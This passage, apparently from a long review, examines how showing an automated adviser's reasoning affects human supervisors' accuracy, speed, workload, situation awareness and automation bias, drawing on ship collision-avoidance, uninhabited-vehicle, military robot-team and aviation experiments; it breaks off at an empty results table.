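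Compared with the original route, the chosen manoeuvre is 23 better on collision risk and 25 better on the regulations. The display would show the crossing rule as the reason and leave out the distance, although the two advantages are nearly equal. If the designers had given collision risk a tenth more weight, its advantage would have been 25.3 and the display would have shown the distance instead, though the ship would have made the same turn. A single reason is quick to read, but when the advantages are this close, the designers' weights determine which reason the supervisor sees.

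The explanation is also one-sided, because it can mention only criteria on which the chosen manoeuvre scores better. The supervisor therefore does not learn about the manoeuvre's disadvantages, in this case a longer detour. The explanation uses the same predictions that produced the choice, so any error in them affects both.

Jose and colleagues think the method supports the decision stage, because it explains a choice between manoeuvres. But much of the information it presents comes from the risk analysis. In the first comparison, the supervisor sees the CPA, but only for the manoeuvres shown.

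### Four officers, four encounters

The explanations appeared on a display that drew on van de Merwe's layers. A map showed the chosen track, the alternative and the original route, with dots spaced to indicate speed, and the predicted movements of other ships. Tables beside the map gave the courses and speeds and the system's information about each target. Each explanation was in a tinted box under the manoeuvre it referred to. The software simulated the encounter in advance to find when the planner would first leave the original route, so that the supervisor could read the explanations before the turn.

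Jose and colleagues showed this display to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck-officer certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters on a ferry route in calm weather and wrote down whether they would accept or decline the proposed manoeuvre. Two encounters involved one other ship and two involved a pair. Own ship was an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots, and the system had the exact position of everything around the boat.

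All four officers accepted the manoeuvre in both single-ship encounters. In the third encounter, two ships approached head-on, and three officers declined the manoeuvre. They wanted to talk to the other ships and then use a manoeuvre that broke a collision regulation. In the fourth, own ship had to give way to one crossing ship and hold its course for another, and three officers accepted.

These refusals are not evidence against the explanations. The planner gives a manoeuvre that breaks a rule the same penalty whether or not the other ships agree to it over the radio. An officer could understand exactly why the system had rejected the manoeuvre and still think that a radio call would solve the problem. The one officer who accepted in the third encounter said that the comparison with the alternative had made the decision easier. Both reactions are compatible with good understanding, which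 an accept-or-decline answer does not measure.

In a questionnaire, the officers rated the explanations as useful for supervision and for understanding the system's reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the display gave them enough information to make the decision. It lacked things they would normally have on a bridge, such as radar plotting tools, a full electronic chart and a camera view, so their doubts may have been more about the display than the explanations. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One thought slower-speed alternatives were unnecessary, since ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. Another expected comparisons to be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly and make a bad choice harder to undo.

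In the first encounter, which was simple, one officer paid little attention to the explanations because the track on the map was enough. Another thought they could be useful with several ships around. The seven students had said much the same about the bare route line, so two small groups with different displays agree on when an explanation is worth showing. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations only on request.

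These findings come from four people. Every encounter included the explanations, so there is no way to tell how the officers would have decided without them. Jose and colleagues add that some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

### Opinions about decisions and speed

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, put a similar question to more people. Their 66 completed surveys came from maritime professionals and students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. For each of two encounters, one clear and one in dense traffic, respondents looked at chart and traffic images and wrote down what they would do. They then saw the images again with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced that decision.

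Most respondents found the assistant's output easy to understand, but few changed their minds. The median answer to "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do" was 2 on a five-point scale, which indicates disagreement. Respondents had little reason to change their plans, because the assistant was always right and they had mostly judged the encounters correctly before seeing its output. The low score therefore doesn't show that the explanations were useless. A survey with some wrong advice would have been more revealing, because a supervisor's job includes keeping to a correct judgement when the system is wrong.

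Some respondents worried that officers would stop doing this. One wrote that an officer with such an assistant "would stop thinking by himself", and others feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic on their own. These are predictions, but they are consistent with the passive decisions that Madsen and colleagues observed in the simulator. Other respondents worried about information overload, distraction and even more alarms on the bridge.

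Opinions about time also differed. One of Jirak's respondents expected the assistant to save time, which the officer could use to analyse more deeply any information the assistant might lack. Jose and colleagues asked their four officers how the explanations affected their reaction speed, and interpreted the answers as a sign of higher workload, probably because there was more information to process. However, the question was about speed, and the study included no separate workload questionnaire. One officer said the explanations could reduce reaction times in complex encounters.

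Nobody measured whether they did. The officers could pause, replay and rewind the videos, although the researchers reminded them that the situation was time-critical. They could stop a video for a minute to compare two tracks without losing any time to act, whereas a student in the 2023 trial might have had only a minute before the ship had to turn.

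## Choosing between two plans for an uninhabited vehicle

A group at the University of Western Australia has timed people's decisions in a task much simpler than avoiding a collision at sea. A person chooses which of two uninhabited vehicles (with nobody on board) should carry out a mission, using advice from software that is sometimes wrong. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each judged 200 missions.

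### The task

Each mission showed a map with a search area and two vehicles, which could travel by air, on land or on water. The student had to pick the better vehicle based on three criteria: how long it would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it would use. Lower numbers were better for all three. Percentages showed how much each criterion mattered in that mission. In an easy mission, one criterion might carry 80% of the weight, so the student only had to compare the vehicles on that one. In a hard mission, two criteria might carry 45% each.

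Four environmental factors, such as rain, also appeared on the map. Each had a symbol showing a letter for the count it affected and a number to add to or subtract from that count. A factor mattered only if its symbol lay on a vehicle's path, and one to three of the four did.

The software did the same calculation and proposed one vehicle as Plan A, leaving the other as Plan B. Students had up to 25 seconds to choose, and running out of time counted as an error. The advice was right in 75% of missions. Students knew that the adviser was only "reasonably reliable", and after every mission they learned whether the advice and their own choice had been right.

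### Catching an error in the bar graphs

Every student did 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one, and the order varied between students. The low-transparency display was a table with a row for each of the three counts, and a taller row meant a greater weight. This added little to the percentages already on the screen.

The high-transparency display also labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each count and added three bar graphs. Each graph had one bar per vehicle, and the bar's height showed the adviser's final score. Symbols above the bar showed every factor the adviser had included, with the amount each had added or subtracted. A green border marked the better bar. The low-transparency display roughly corresponds to level 1 of the SAT model, and the high-transparency display to all three levels.

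The adviser's only errors were missing an environmental factor or getting its effect wrong. Suppose arrival time carries 80% of the weight, an aircraft needs 20 minutes and a ground vehicle needs 24. The map shows rain on the aircraft's path that adds 8 minutes, so the aircraft really needs 28 and the ground vehicle is better. If the adviser misses the rain, the aircraft's bar shows 20 with no rain symbol above it, and the adviser recommends the aircraft. A student who sees rain on the map but not on the graph knows what went wrong. If the adviser includes the rain but adds only 3 minutes, the bar shows 23 with a rain symbol above it. The student then has to notice that the graph shows 3 minutes for rain and the map shows 8.

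With the low-transparency display, the same student would see only that the adviser recommended the aircraft and treated arrival time as important. The student could check the advice only by doing the sum.

In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the adviser made an error that did not affect its choice, such as missing a factor that changed a score only slightly. Tatasciore and colleagues included these errors so that students could not reject Plan A whenever they saw a mistake.

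Like the analysis layer on van de Merwe's ship display, the graphs show what comes between the raw data and the decision. But the adviser assesses which vehicle suits a mission rather than which objects pose a threat, and nothing on the map moves while the student thinks.

### More agreement, a second sooner

The table gives the averages for all 131 students.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
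|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for rejecting wrong advice. In 100 missions, the adviser was right 75 times, and students rejected about 10 of those recommendations with the low display and 7 with the high one. It was wrong 25 times, and students accepted about 7 of those recommendations with either display. Overall, they chose the right vehicle in about 82% of missions with the low display and 86% with the high one.

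The adviser with the low display seems to have made the students faster but not more accurate. In 20 practice missions without an adviser, they had chosen correctly 82% to 84% of the time and taken about 14 seconds. The comparison is rough, because the students were new to the task during practice and would probably have improved anyway.

Students decided a second sooner with the high display, even though it showed more. The simplest explanation is that the graphs spared them the arithmetic. With the low display, a student has to find the symbols that lie on a path, work out which count each one affects, and add or subtract the numbers. The high display graphs the results, so the student can compare them directly.

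Another possible explanation is that some students used the graphs to check the advice, while others took them as a reason not to check. Accepting Plan A without checking is quick and gives the right answer three times out of four. Students accepted neither more wrong advice, as they would have if they had all stopped checking, nor less, as they should have if they had all compared every symbol on the map with the graphs. Comparing symbols may also catch about as many errors as doing the sums, but faster.

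The experiment therefore supports the view that showing people a system's analysis need not slow them down. Tatasciore and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about it. A student can choose the right vehicle because it has the most green borders, without being able to name the factors on its path. SAGAT questions about the map would have distinguished this student from one who understood the mission.

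### Sensitivity and bias

The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from which answer they prefer to give. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%, because 84% of a normal distribution lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean. Sensitivity and bias are then

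d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives a person an impression of how good it is. These impressions vary, but on average they are better for correct recommendations than for wrong ones. The distance between the two averages is d′, so a d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The person accepts any recommendation whose impression passes some threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means that the threshold is low, so the person leans towards accepting recommendations.

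A hypothetical user who accepts 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice has a z(H) of 0.84 and a z(F) of −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. If a more transparent display raises the acceptance of correct advice to 90% and leaves the acceptance of wrong advice at 40%, z(H) rises to 1.28, d′ rises to 1.53 and c falls to −0.51. The user has become both more sensitive and more biased, although they accept wrong advice as often as before.

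If the user's bias had stayed at −0.29 while d′ rose to 1.53, the user would have accepted 86% of correct advice and only 32% of wrong advice. Instead, the user accepted more correct advice and as much wrong advice as before. The students in the experiment did much the same. Their stronger bias towards agreeing shows only that the better display did not help them reject more wrong advice, not that they accepted more of it.

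A lean towards agreeing is also reasonable when the adviser is usually right. For a person who wants to make as many correct choices as possible, the ideal bias is

c = −ln(p/(1 − p))/d′

where p is the share of advice that is correct. With p at 75%, this gives −0.61 for the students' average sensitivity with the low display and −0.51 with the high one. Their actual values were −0.25 and −0.39. By this standard the students agreed too little, and the high display brought them closer to the ideal.

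The formula weights both kinds of error equally, as the experiment did. If accepting wrong advice is three times as serious as rejecting correct advice, the ideal c for this adviser is zero, and any bias towards agreeing is excessive. The imbalance is probably at least that large for a ship's supervisor, since wrongly approving a turn can cause a collision, while wrongly rejecting one usually leads to a detour.

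### Signs of automation bias

The value c is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it also falls when people accept more correct advice. The share of wrong advice accepted is a closer measure, but it includes cases where the student would have made the same mistake without the advice.

In the practice missions, which had no adviser, students chose wrongly about 17% of the time, compared with about 28% in missions where the adviser was wrong. The comparison is rough, because the missions with wrong advice may have been harder. An error could mislead the adviser only if an environmental factor affected the choice. Still, the gap, which the graphs did not reduce, is large enough to suggest that wrong advice led some students to choose the wrong plan.

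### Telling people how sure the adviser is

A display could also show people when to be careful. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Of every 100 recommendations, 5 of the 50 labelled "highly confident" were wrong, as were 20 of the 50 labelled "somewhat confident".

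The students who saw the confidence labels did no better than the other 64 on accuracy, speed or workload, with either display. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected a "somewhat confident" label to make students study the graphs more carefully, so that confidence and transparency together would help more than either alone.

They did use the labels, however:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
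|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time to a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The lower-confidence label made students more reluctant to accept any advice, right or wrong. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) did not differ significantly between the two labels, despite the extra 1.7 seconds. Some of the delay may come from the larger share of rejections rather than from extra care. Over a third of the correct decisions were rejections with the lower-confidence label, compared with about 7% with the high-confidence label, and rejecting a plan probably takes longer because the student has to find something wrong with it.

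The students accepted about 5 of the 20 wrong recommendations labeled lower confidence and 2 of the 5 labeled high confidence. That makes 7 in 100 missions, the same as without labels, though the labels changed which wrong recommendations the students accepted.

One reason may be that the researchers assigned the labels at random within the correct recommendations and within the wrong ones. A student who saw "somewhat confident" knew that an error was more likely but not where to look for it. A ship's system might be unsure because of a poor radar return, and a supervisor who knew this could check the radar.

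Confidence information worked better in at least one earlier study, in which McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for decisions about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who always did the opposite would usually have been right, and some reported doing this. In the 2024 experiment, someone who always did the opposite of "somewhat confident" advice would have been wrong 60% of the time.

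Confidence labels also did not help in a simulated ship task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants steered a ship away from another one, with an aid that recommended turning left or right. In one of the two experiments, half the participants also saw how confident the aid was.

In their other experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand that the aid considered the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the collision regulations. These students followed the aid more often than participants in an earlier study without this explanation, who had followed it 71% of the time although it was right 87% of the time. They also kept the ships farther apart. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take the regulations into account, so the students may have followed it more because it agreed more often with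 the rules they had just learned. If the explanation did help, it has a practical advantage over an extra panel because people read it once beforehand, not while another ship is approaching.

### When showing the working saves time

Other experiments with the two-plan task found fairly similar effects on accuracy but different effects on time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest time saving. Its 193 participants saw either the full graphs or a medium version that showed the adviser's final scores without the factors behind them. Correct decisions took 18.0 seconds with the medium version and 13.5 with the full one. With the full version, acceptance of correct advice was also higher (94% versus 88%), and workload was lower (53.0 versus 57.6 on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale).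 As in the 2024 study, participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice.

The saving of 4.5 seconds is much larger than the one second saved in the 2024 experiment, even though the displays differed by less. The instructions probably explain this. Participants had to say whether the adviser's information was accurate as well as which plan was better, so they had to check it. Participants who see only a final score have to redo the sum to check it, while those who see the working can compare it with the map. Gegoff and colleagues credit the speed to their use of icons and graphs, where other studies had mostly used text, and both explanations may be right.

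The adviser was right 65% of the time for half the participants and 90% for the rest. With the medium display, people rejected more correct advice from the less reliable adviser, and the full display removed this difference. But participants with the full display rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable adviser and only 65% from the more reliable one. They seem to have looked less closely when the adviser was more reliable. This is a concern for ships, because operators would hardly accept a collision-avoidance system unless it was right more than 90% of the time.

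In all these experiments the extra information came with a recommendation. But in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students each do 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The students saw no extra information, the medium version or the full version. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 with the medium version and 15.7 with the full one.

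At face value, showing a little of the analysis adds nearly six seconds to the decision, and showing all of it adds one and a half. However, only the students who saw extra information had to judge whether it was accurate. They gave this answer after choosing a vehicle, but they probably checked the information beforehand, while they were being timed. Some of the delay therefore comes from this extra task rather than from reading a fuller display. The comparison between the medium and full versions does not have this problem, and it agrees with the 2023 result. Of the three versions, the one that showed scores without the working led to the slowest choices. A navigator would be in a similar position if a ship's display coloured a target red without giving its CPA.

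Recommendations made the students faster (16.1 seconds against 17.4) and more accurate (89% against 85%). Students judged the accuracy of the information correctly 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them, but this did not lead to better choices. The small difference gives slight support to some researchers' argument that people study information more carefully when they have no recommendation to rely on. The extra information made choices more accurate only in the missions with recommendations, although the experiment did not establish that its benefit differed between the two conditions.

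### Unchanged times and worse decisions

Not every study with this kind of task found a gain in speed. According to the 2024 paper, a 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft on the effect of doing another task at the same time found that more transparency improved accuracy and strengthened the bias towards agreeing with the system, but changed neither decision time nor workload. The same paper reports that transparency increased automation bias in a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, where participants using a more transparent system rejected wrong advice less often and were less able to tell it from correct advice.

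*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* suggests how this can happen. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but they paid for each use, and some decisions had more money at stake than others. With a more transparent adviser, they used the calculator less and were no more accurate. Greater transparency also removed the extra time that people otherwise took over high-risk decisions. This made those decisions faster, but a good supervisor should slow down when the stakes are high.

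Asking people to be careful does not seem to solve the problem. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message telling them to take their time and check the display whenever their trust in the adviser seemed misplaced, but the message did not make them more accurate. High transparency again improved accuracy, decision time and workload.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only for participants with better control of their attention. An average gain of a few percentage points may therefore combine a larger gain for some operators with none for others, so a control centre that gives everyone the same screen may help only some of them.

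All of these people had at least most of the time they wanted. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared a 25-second limit with a 12-second one. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and raised workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Correct decisions in the 131-student experiment took about 11 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would have interrupted many of them with any of the displays.

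## US military studies of robot teams

Several years before the ship and two-plan experiments, the US armed forces began studying how much a supervisor should see. They wanted one operator to manage a team of robots. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) set out the SAT model for the US Army Research Laboratory as a guide to what that operator's screen should contain. Army and university researchers then tested the model in simulations where an "agent", a program that assesses a situation and proposes what to do, helped a person run several vehicles. In several of these studies, operators made better decisions with more transparency, but the effect on time varied between studies and SA seldom improved.

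### Defending a base with six vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students used six uncrewed vehicles (two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats) to defend a simulated base. For each mission, a commander said what was needed, an intelligent agent proposed a recommended plan and a backup, and the student chose one.

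Every student did eight missions with each of three displays. The sparsest showed the vehicles and routes in each plan. The middle one added the agent's reasoning. The fullest also showed each plan's predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction was. The extra information appeared as text, in a pie chart and in the appearance of the vehicle symbols on the map.

The recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions because the agent lacked information the student had, such as a new intelligence report or a change in what the commander wanted. For example, the agent might recommend a ground vehicle because it will arrive first, when a report has just warned of a flooded road. If the display shows that the recommendation depends on arriving first, the student can tell which assumption the flood undermines without having to work it out from the route alone.

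Students accepted more good recommendations and rejected more bad ones when they saw the system's reasoning, and they did best with the fullest display. They did not take significantly longer, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of task with a redesigned screen and got a different result for time, reported in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. The table is based on the account of both studies in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*.

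| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsest display | Plan only | Plan and reasoning |
| Middle display | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and predictions |
| Fullest display | Plan, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty | Plan, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty |
| Accuracy | Better with reasoning, best with the fullest display | Best with the fullest display |
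| Response time | No significant difference | Longer with the fullest display |
| Workload | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The layout may explain the disagreement. Mercado's screen put much of the extra information on the map, where students were already looking. The later screen moved most of it to a separate area below the map, as text and a sliding scale, so students had to look back and forth.

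Another possible explanation is that the studies started from different baseline displays. Adding reasoning to a bare plan can spare people some thinking, which may offset the extra reading time. Students who already have the reasoning save less when the screen adds predictions and uncertainty. However, this explanation depends on what the sparsest display contained, and the published descriptions conflict. In their summary, Stowers and colleagues write that it showed only the map and the proposed routes. If so, both studies started from a bare plan, and layout is the more likely explanation.

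Students in the later study rated the display with uncertainty the least usable of the three, although they made their best decisions with it. A designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the wrong display. Stowers and colleagues considered the extra time a minor drawback, which seems fair for a base with minutes to spare but less so for a ship about to collide.

Later experiments support some of these results. The two-plan studies in Western Australia, whose task closely resembles this one, also found that transparency made choices more accurate. Van de Merwe's navigators likewise reported no more workload with a fuller display, and took longer when it showed the system's reasoning. However, Tatasciore and colleagues' students did not show the earlier improvement in rejecting bad advice, perhaps because their adviser was wrong less often and people check a more reliable adviser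 less closely, as they did in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment.

### A robot that carries supplies

Neither base-defence study reported a test of SA. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also describes an experiment by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues that included one. Participants watched a simulated street scene for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried an infantry squad's supplies. The robot chose for itself whether to move on, go round an obstacle or take cover.

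Each participant used four displays. The simplest showed the robot's position, resources and current goal. A second added the robot's main motive, such as saving time, and a third added its predicted resource use and arrival time. The fullest display also marked uncertain information with a halo around the icon.

Participants understood the robot's reasoning (level 2 SA) and predicted its future state (level 3 SA) better when the display included predictions than when it stopped at the motive. Their level 1 SA and workload did not change. The halos brought no further benefit.

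This is fairly good evidence that predictions help, although participants could have read some of the answers off the display, as van de Merwe's navigators could. The gain was also in awareness of the robot rather than of the street, where the threats were.

Bhaskara reviewed five of these early studies in 2017 and found that only one, by Selkowitz's group, had measured situation awareness. But the full report on the convoy experiments shows that they measured it too, with less encouraging results.

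### Changing a convoy's route

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 60 participants each, most of them around 20 years old. Participants supervised a convoy made up of the vehicle they were riding in, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. Icons on a map marked possible dangers ahead, such as fog, heavy traffic or a bomb. When the convoy approached one, an agent called RoboLeader suggested another route, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

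Each participant did three missions of about half an hour, with six suggestions in each. Four were right, and the other two were wrong because of updates from the commander, such as a report that a danger had cleared. Participants also had to watch the camera feeds for hostile people and read messages roughly every 30 seconds, some meant for other units.

A third of the participants saw only the agent's suggestion. Another third also saw the reason, such as "due to Potential IED" (a homemade bomb). The rest saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the information. The reason is a very small risk analysis, since it names the danger the suggestion is meant to avoid.

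Eighteen of the commander's messages in each mission were SA questions, six per level. Level 1 questions were about people and objects around the convoy, level 2 questions were about the participant's reasons for choosing a route, and level 3 questions were about threats ahead. The table gives the averages for the first experiment, in which the map showed dangers on the planned route but not on the alternative. SA scores could be negative.

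| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Level 1 SA | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Level 2 SA | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Level 3 SA | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Bias (c) | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

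People who saw the reason accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as people who saw none, and took no longer. The reason was only a few words long and added no new facts, since every participant already had the information needed to choose the right route. It probably helped by showing people which fact to check. For example, someone who reads that the suggested route avoids fog only has to remember whether the commander said the fog had lifted.

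The sensitivity and bias values in the last two rows are approximate because they were calculated from group averages, using the formulas in the previous section. For an agent that is right two times in three, the ideal bias at these sensitivities is about −0.5, −0.3 and −0.4. People who saw only the suggestion and people who saw the age of the information therefore agreed too readily. Those who saw the reason alone were close to the ideal. They also gave the agent the lowest trust ratings, which suggests they judged it more critically.

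Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest that the age was ambiguous, because a bomb reported four hours earlier might or might not still be there. People who could not interpret it may have left the decision to the agent. The confidence labels in the 2024 two-plan experiment were similarly hard to act on.

The SA scores are harder to interpret. Level 2 scores did not differ significantly between the groups, although the SAT model predicts that reasoning information should support that level. Level 3 scores rose steadily with transparency, but only a test for a linear trend reached significance. Level 1 scores were higher in the group that saw the age of the information than in the group that saw the reason alone. Knowing a report's age probably would not help anyone notice people beside the road. Wright and colleagues think it more likely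 that this group neglected the route decisions and focused on the surroundings instead.

### Dangers on both routes

In the second experiment, the map also showed dangers on the alternative route. The agent's explanations were therefore longer, listing each danger on both routes and the weight the agent had given it.

| | Suggestion only | With reasons | With reasons and their age |
|---|---|---|---|
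| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Decision time | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Level 1 SA | 1.60 | 2.25 | 1.55 |
| Level 2 SA | 14.80 | 13.20 | 15.20 |
| Level 3 SA | 2.90 | 0.45 | 2.00 |

This time, showing the reasoning did not improve decisions or any level of situation awareness. Decisions took slightly longer with it, by about 1.7 seconds. This difference fell just short of significance overall but was significant when people correctly accepted a suggestion. Workload did not differ significantly.

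A likely explanation is that the map already gave people the information they needed to judge the agent's suggestions. Among people who saw only suggestions, those with dangers marked on both routes accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestion, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. But they also rejected 3.75 of the 12 right ones, up from 0.85. Seeing more raw information about the situation made people more willing to overrule the agent, including when it was right, and the long explanations did not correct this. The comparison suggests that on a ship, a risk analysis adds most when the supervisor can't easily see the information behind it.

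Before the missions, participants answered a questionnaire about their attitude to automation, which gave each a score for "complacency potential". Low scorers rejected more wrong suggestions than high scorers when the agent explained itself, but about as many when it gave only suggestions.

The report's summary says that the ambiguous extra information, the age of each report, appeared to encourage complacency in this experiment, with worse performance and shorter decision times. The results only partly support this. Overall decision times and route scores were practically the same with and without the ages. With the ages shown, people spent less time on wrong answers (12.7 seconds, down from 15.2) and spotted fewer hostile targets on the cameras (40, down from 48), but both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

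### When a quick decision is a bad sign

Wright and colleagues timed decisions partly to distinguish complacency from honest mistakes. An operator who accepts a wrong suggestion after a long pause has probably tried to judge it and failed, while one who accepts it at once has probably not tried. Faster decisions can therefore count against a display, although other studies treat them as a benefit.

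They also reasoned that longer explanations take longer to read and think about. If people who receive more text still decide as quickly, they must be spending less time on something else, and it is important to know what that is.

Comparing displays only by time can favor one that makes people careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bare suggestion takes 2 seconds to read and 9 to check, for a total of 11. A full explanation takes 5 seconds to read. If it makes checking easier and cuts the check to 6 seconds, the total is still 11. If it instead reassures people so much that they skip the 9-second check half the time, the average total falls to 9.5 seconds.

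The simulation paused when a participant acknowledged a suggestion and stayed paused until they decided. The convoy's situation didn't force a quick answer, so a short decision time was more likely to reflect how much thought the participant chose to give the suggestion.

People usually take longer over hard cases and get more of them wrong, so wrong answers tend to be slower than right ones. In the second experiment, wrong answers were about 3 seconds slower both among people who saw only suggestions and among people who saw reasons, but less than a second slower among those who also saw the ages. This is the best evidence in the report that some people had stopped deliberating, although the groups had about 20 people each and the comparison leaves out anyone who made no errors.

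Decision time alone is a poor measure of complacency. In the first experiment, the group that saw the age of the information accepted many wrong suggestions without deciding faster. In the 2024 two-plan experiment, students decided a second sooner with the fuller display and accepted no more wrong advice. Short decision times are worrying when people also accept more wrong advice, or when they stop slowing down for decisions that deserve more care, as they did in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*.

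### Drones that report by voice

*Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Navy, found a clearer increase in workload. The researchers were preparing for software agents that would play aircrew in training for the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft. An instructor would have to follow what the agents were doing while also assessing the trainee. To test this on ordinary people, the researchers turned the aircraft's hunt for submarines into a fishing game.

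Forty-five participants each worked with five drones, all of which reported by speech. Three reported the size, pattern and movement of fish, and the participant directed the other two by voice to drop bait, nets and flashbangs. A sea monster wandered the map and jammed the sensors.

The transparency level determined how much detail the drones reported. If a drone could not drop its line, it reported "Error" at the low level and "Error, Deployment" at the medium level. At the high level, it also gave the cause, such as having run out of spotted bait. Each participant played at only one level and answered SAGAT questions during the game.

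Neither SA nor fishing performance differed significantly between the levels. Participants at the high level reported significantly higher workload than those at the low level, specifically more mental demand and time pressure. Bond and colleagues attributed this to the constant stream of long spoken reports, which participants had to listen to while waiting for an opening to give a command.

The finding on situation awareness is weak evidence that transparency made no difference, because only 14 to 16 people were tested at each transparency level and the game was hard. Fishing accuracy averaged 42% at the medium level and 46% at the high one. The performance measure could still detect a large effect, since participants who wrote their own voice commands scored 57%, against 39% for those who used ready-made ones. There were also hints that fuller reports helped. Participants at the low level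 used up more fishing supplies than the others, and those at the high level never caught a wrong fish.

The increase in workload contrasts with the base-defence and convoy studies, where the agent's explanations appeared on a screen. People can skip text or come back to it after dealing with something more urgent, but they can't skim a spoken report, and in this game they could not easily talk over one. A ship's system that read its risk analysis aloud might also increase workload, even if displaying the same words would not.

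## Pilots, power-plant crews and train drivers

Many participants in the two-plan and robot-team experiments were students who had just learned the task. Professionals already know where to look and usually have other duties while the automation runs, so extra information could help them less or distract them more. Researchers have tested this with army aviators, airline pilots, nuclear crews and trained metro drivers, although the equipment was often less representative of the real job than the participants were.

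### Army aviators and a panel about their own workload

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators used a desktop program in place of an aircraft and did four tasks at once: they turned off warning lights, answered radio calls to their own callsign, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and kept two leaking fuel tanks near a set level.

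Software could take over any of the four jobs. It estimated the aviator's workload from a model of how the current tasks interfere with one another. When the estimate rose above a limit, it picked the job whose removal would help most. With voluntary handoffs, it turned that job's switch red and left the decision to the aviator. With forced handoffs, it took over the job and later returned it without the aviator's approval. The software was only about as good at the jobs as a novice, or slightly better, so handing everything over was a poor strategy.

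The transparent display had an extra panel with the workload estimate, the limits that triggered a handoff, and some settings the aviator could change. The opaque display had only the switches. The panel showed why the software acted, but those reasons concerned the aviator's state and not any outside danger, so the study is only indirect evidence about a ship's risk analysis.

Each aviator did a ten-minute session with each combination of display and handoff. The simulation froze at intervals for SAGAT questions, which Vogl and colleagues scored from 0 to 1. In the table, higher numbers are better in every row except workload.

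| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
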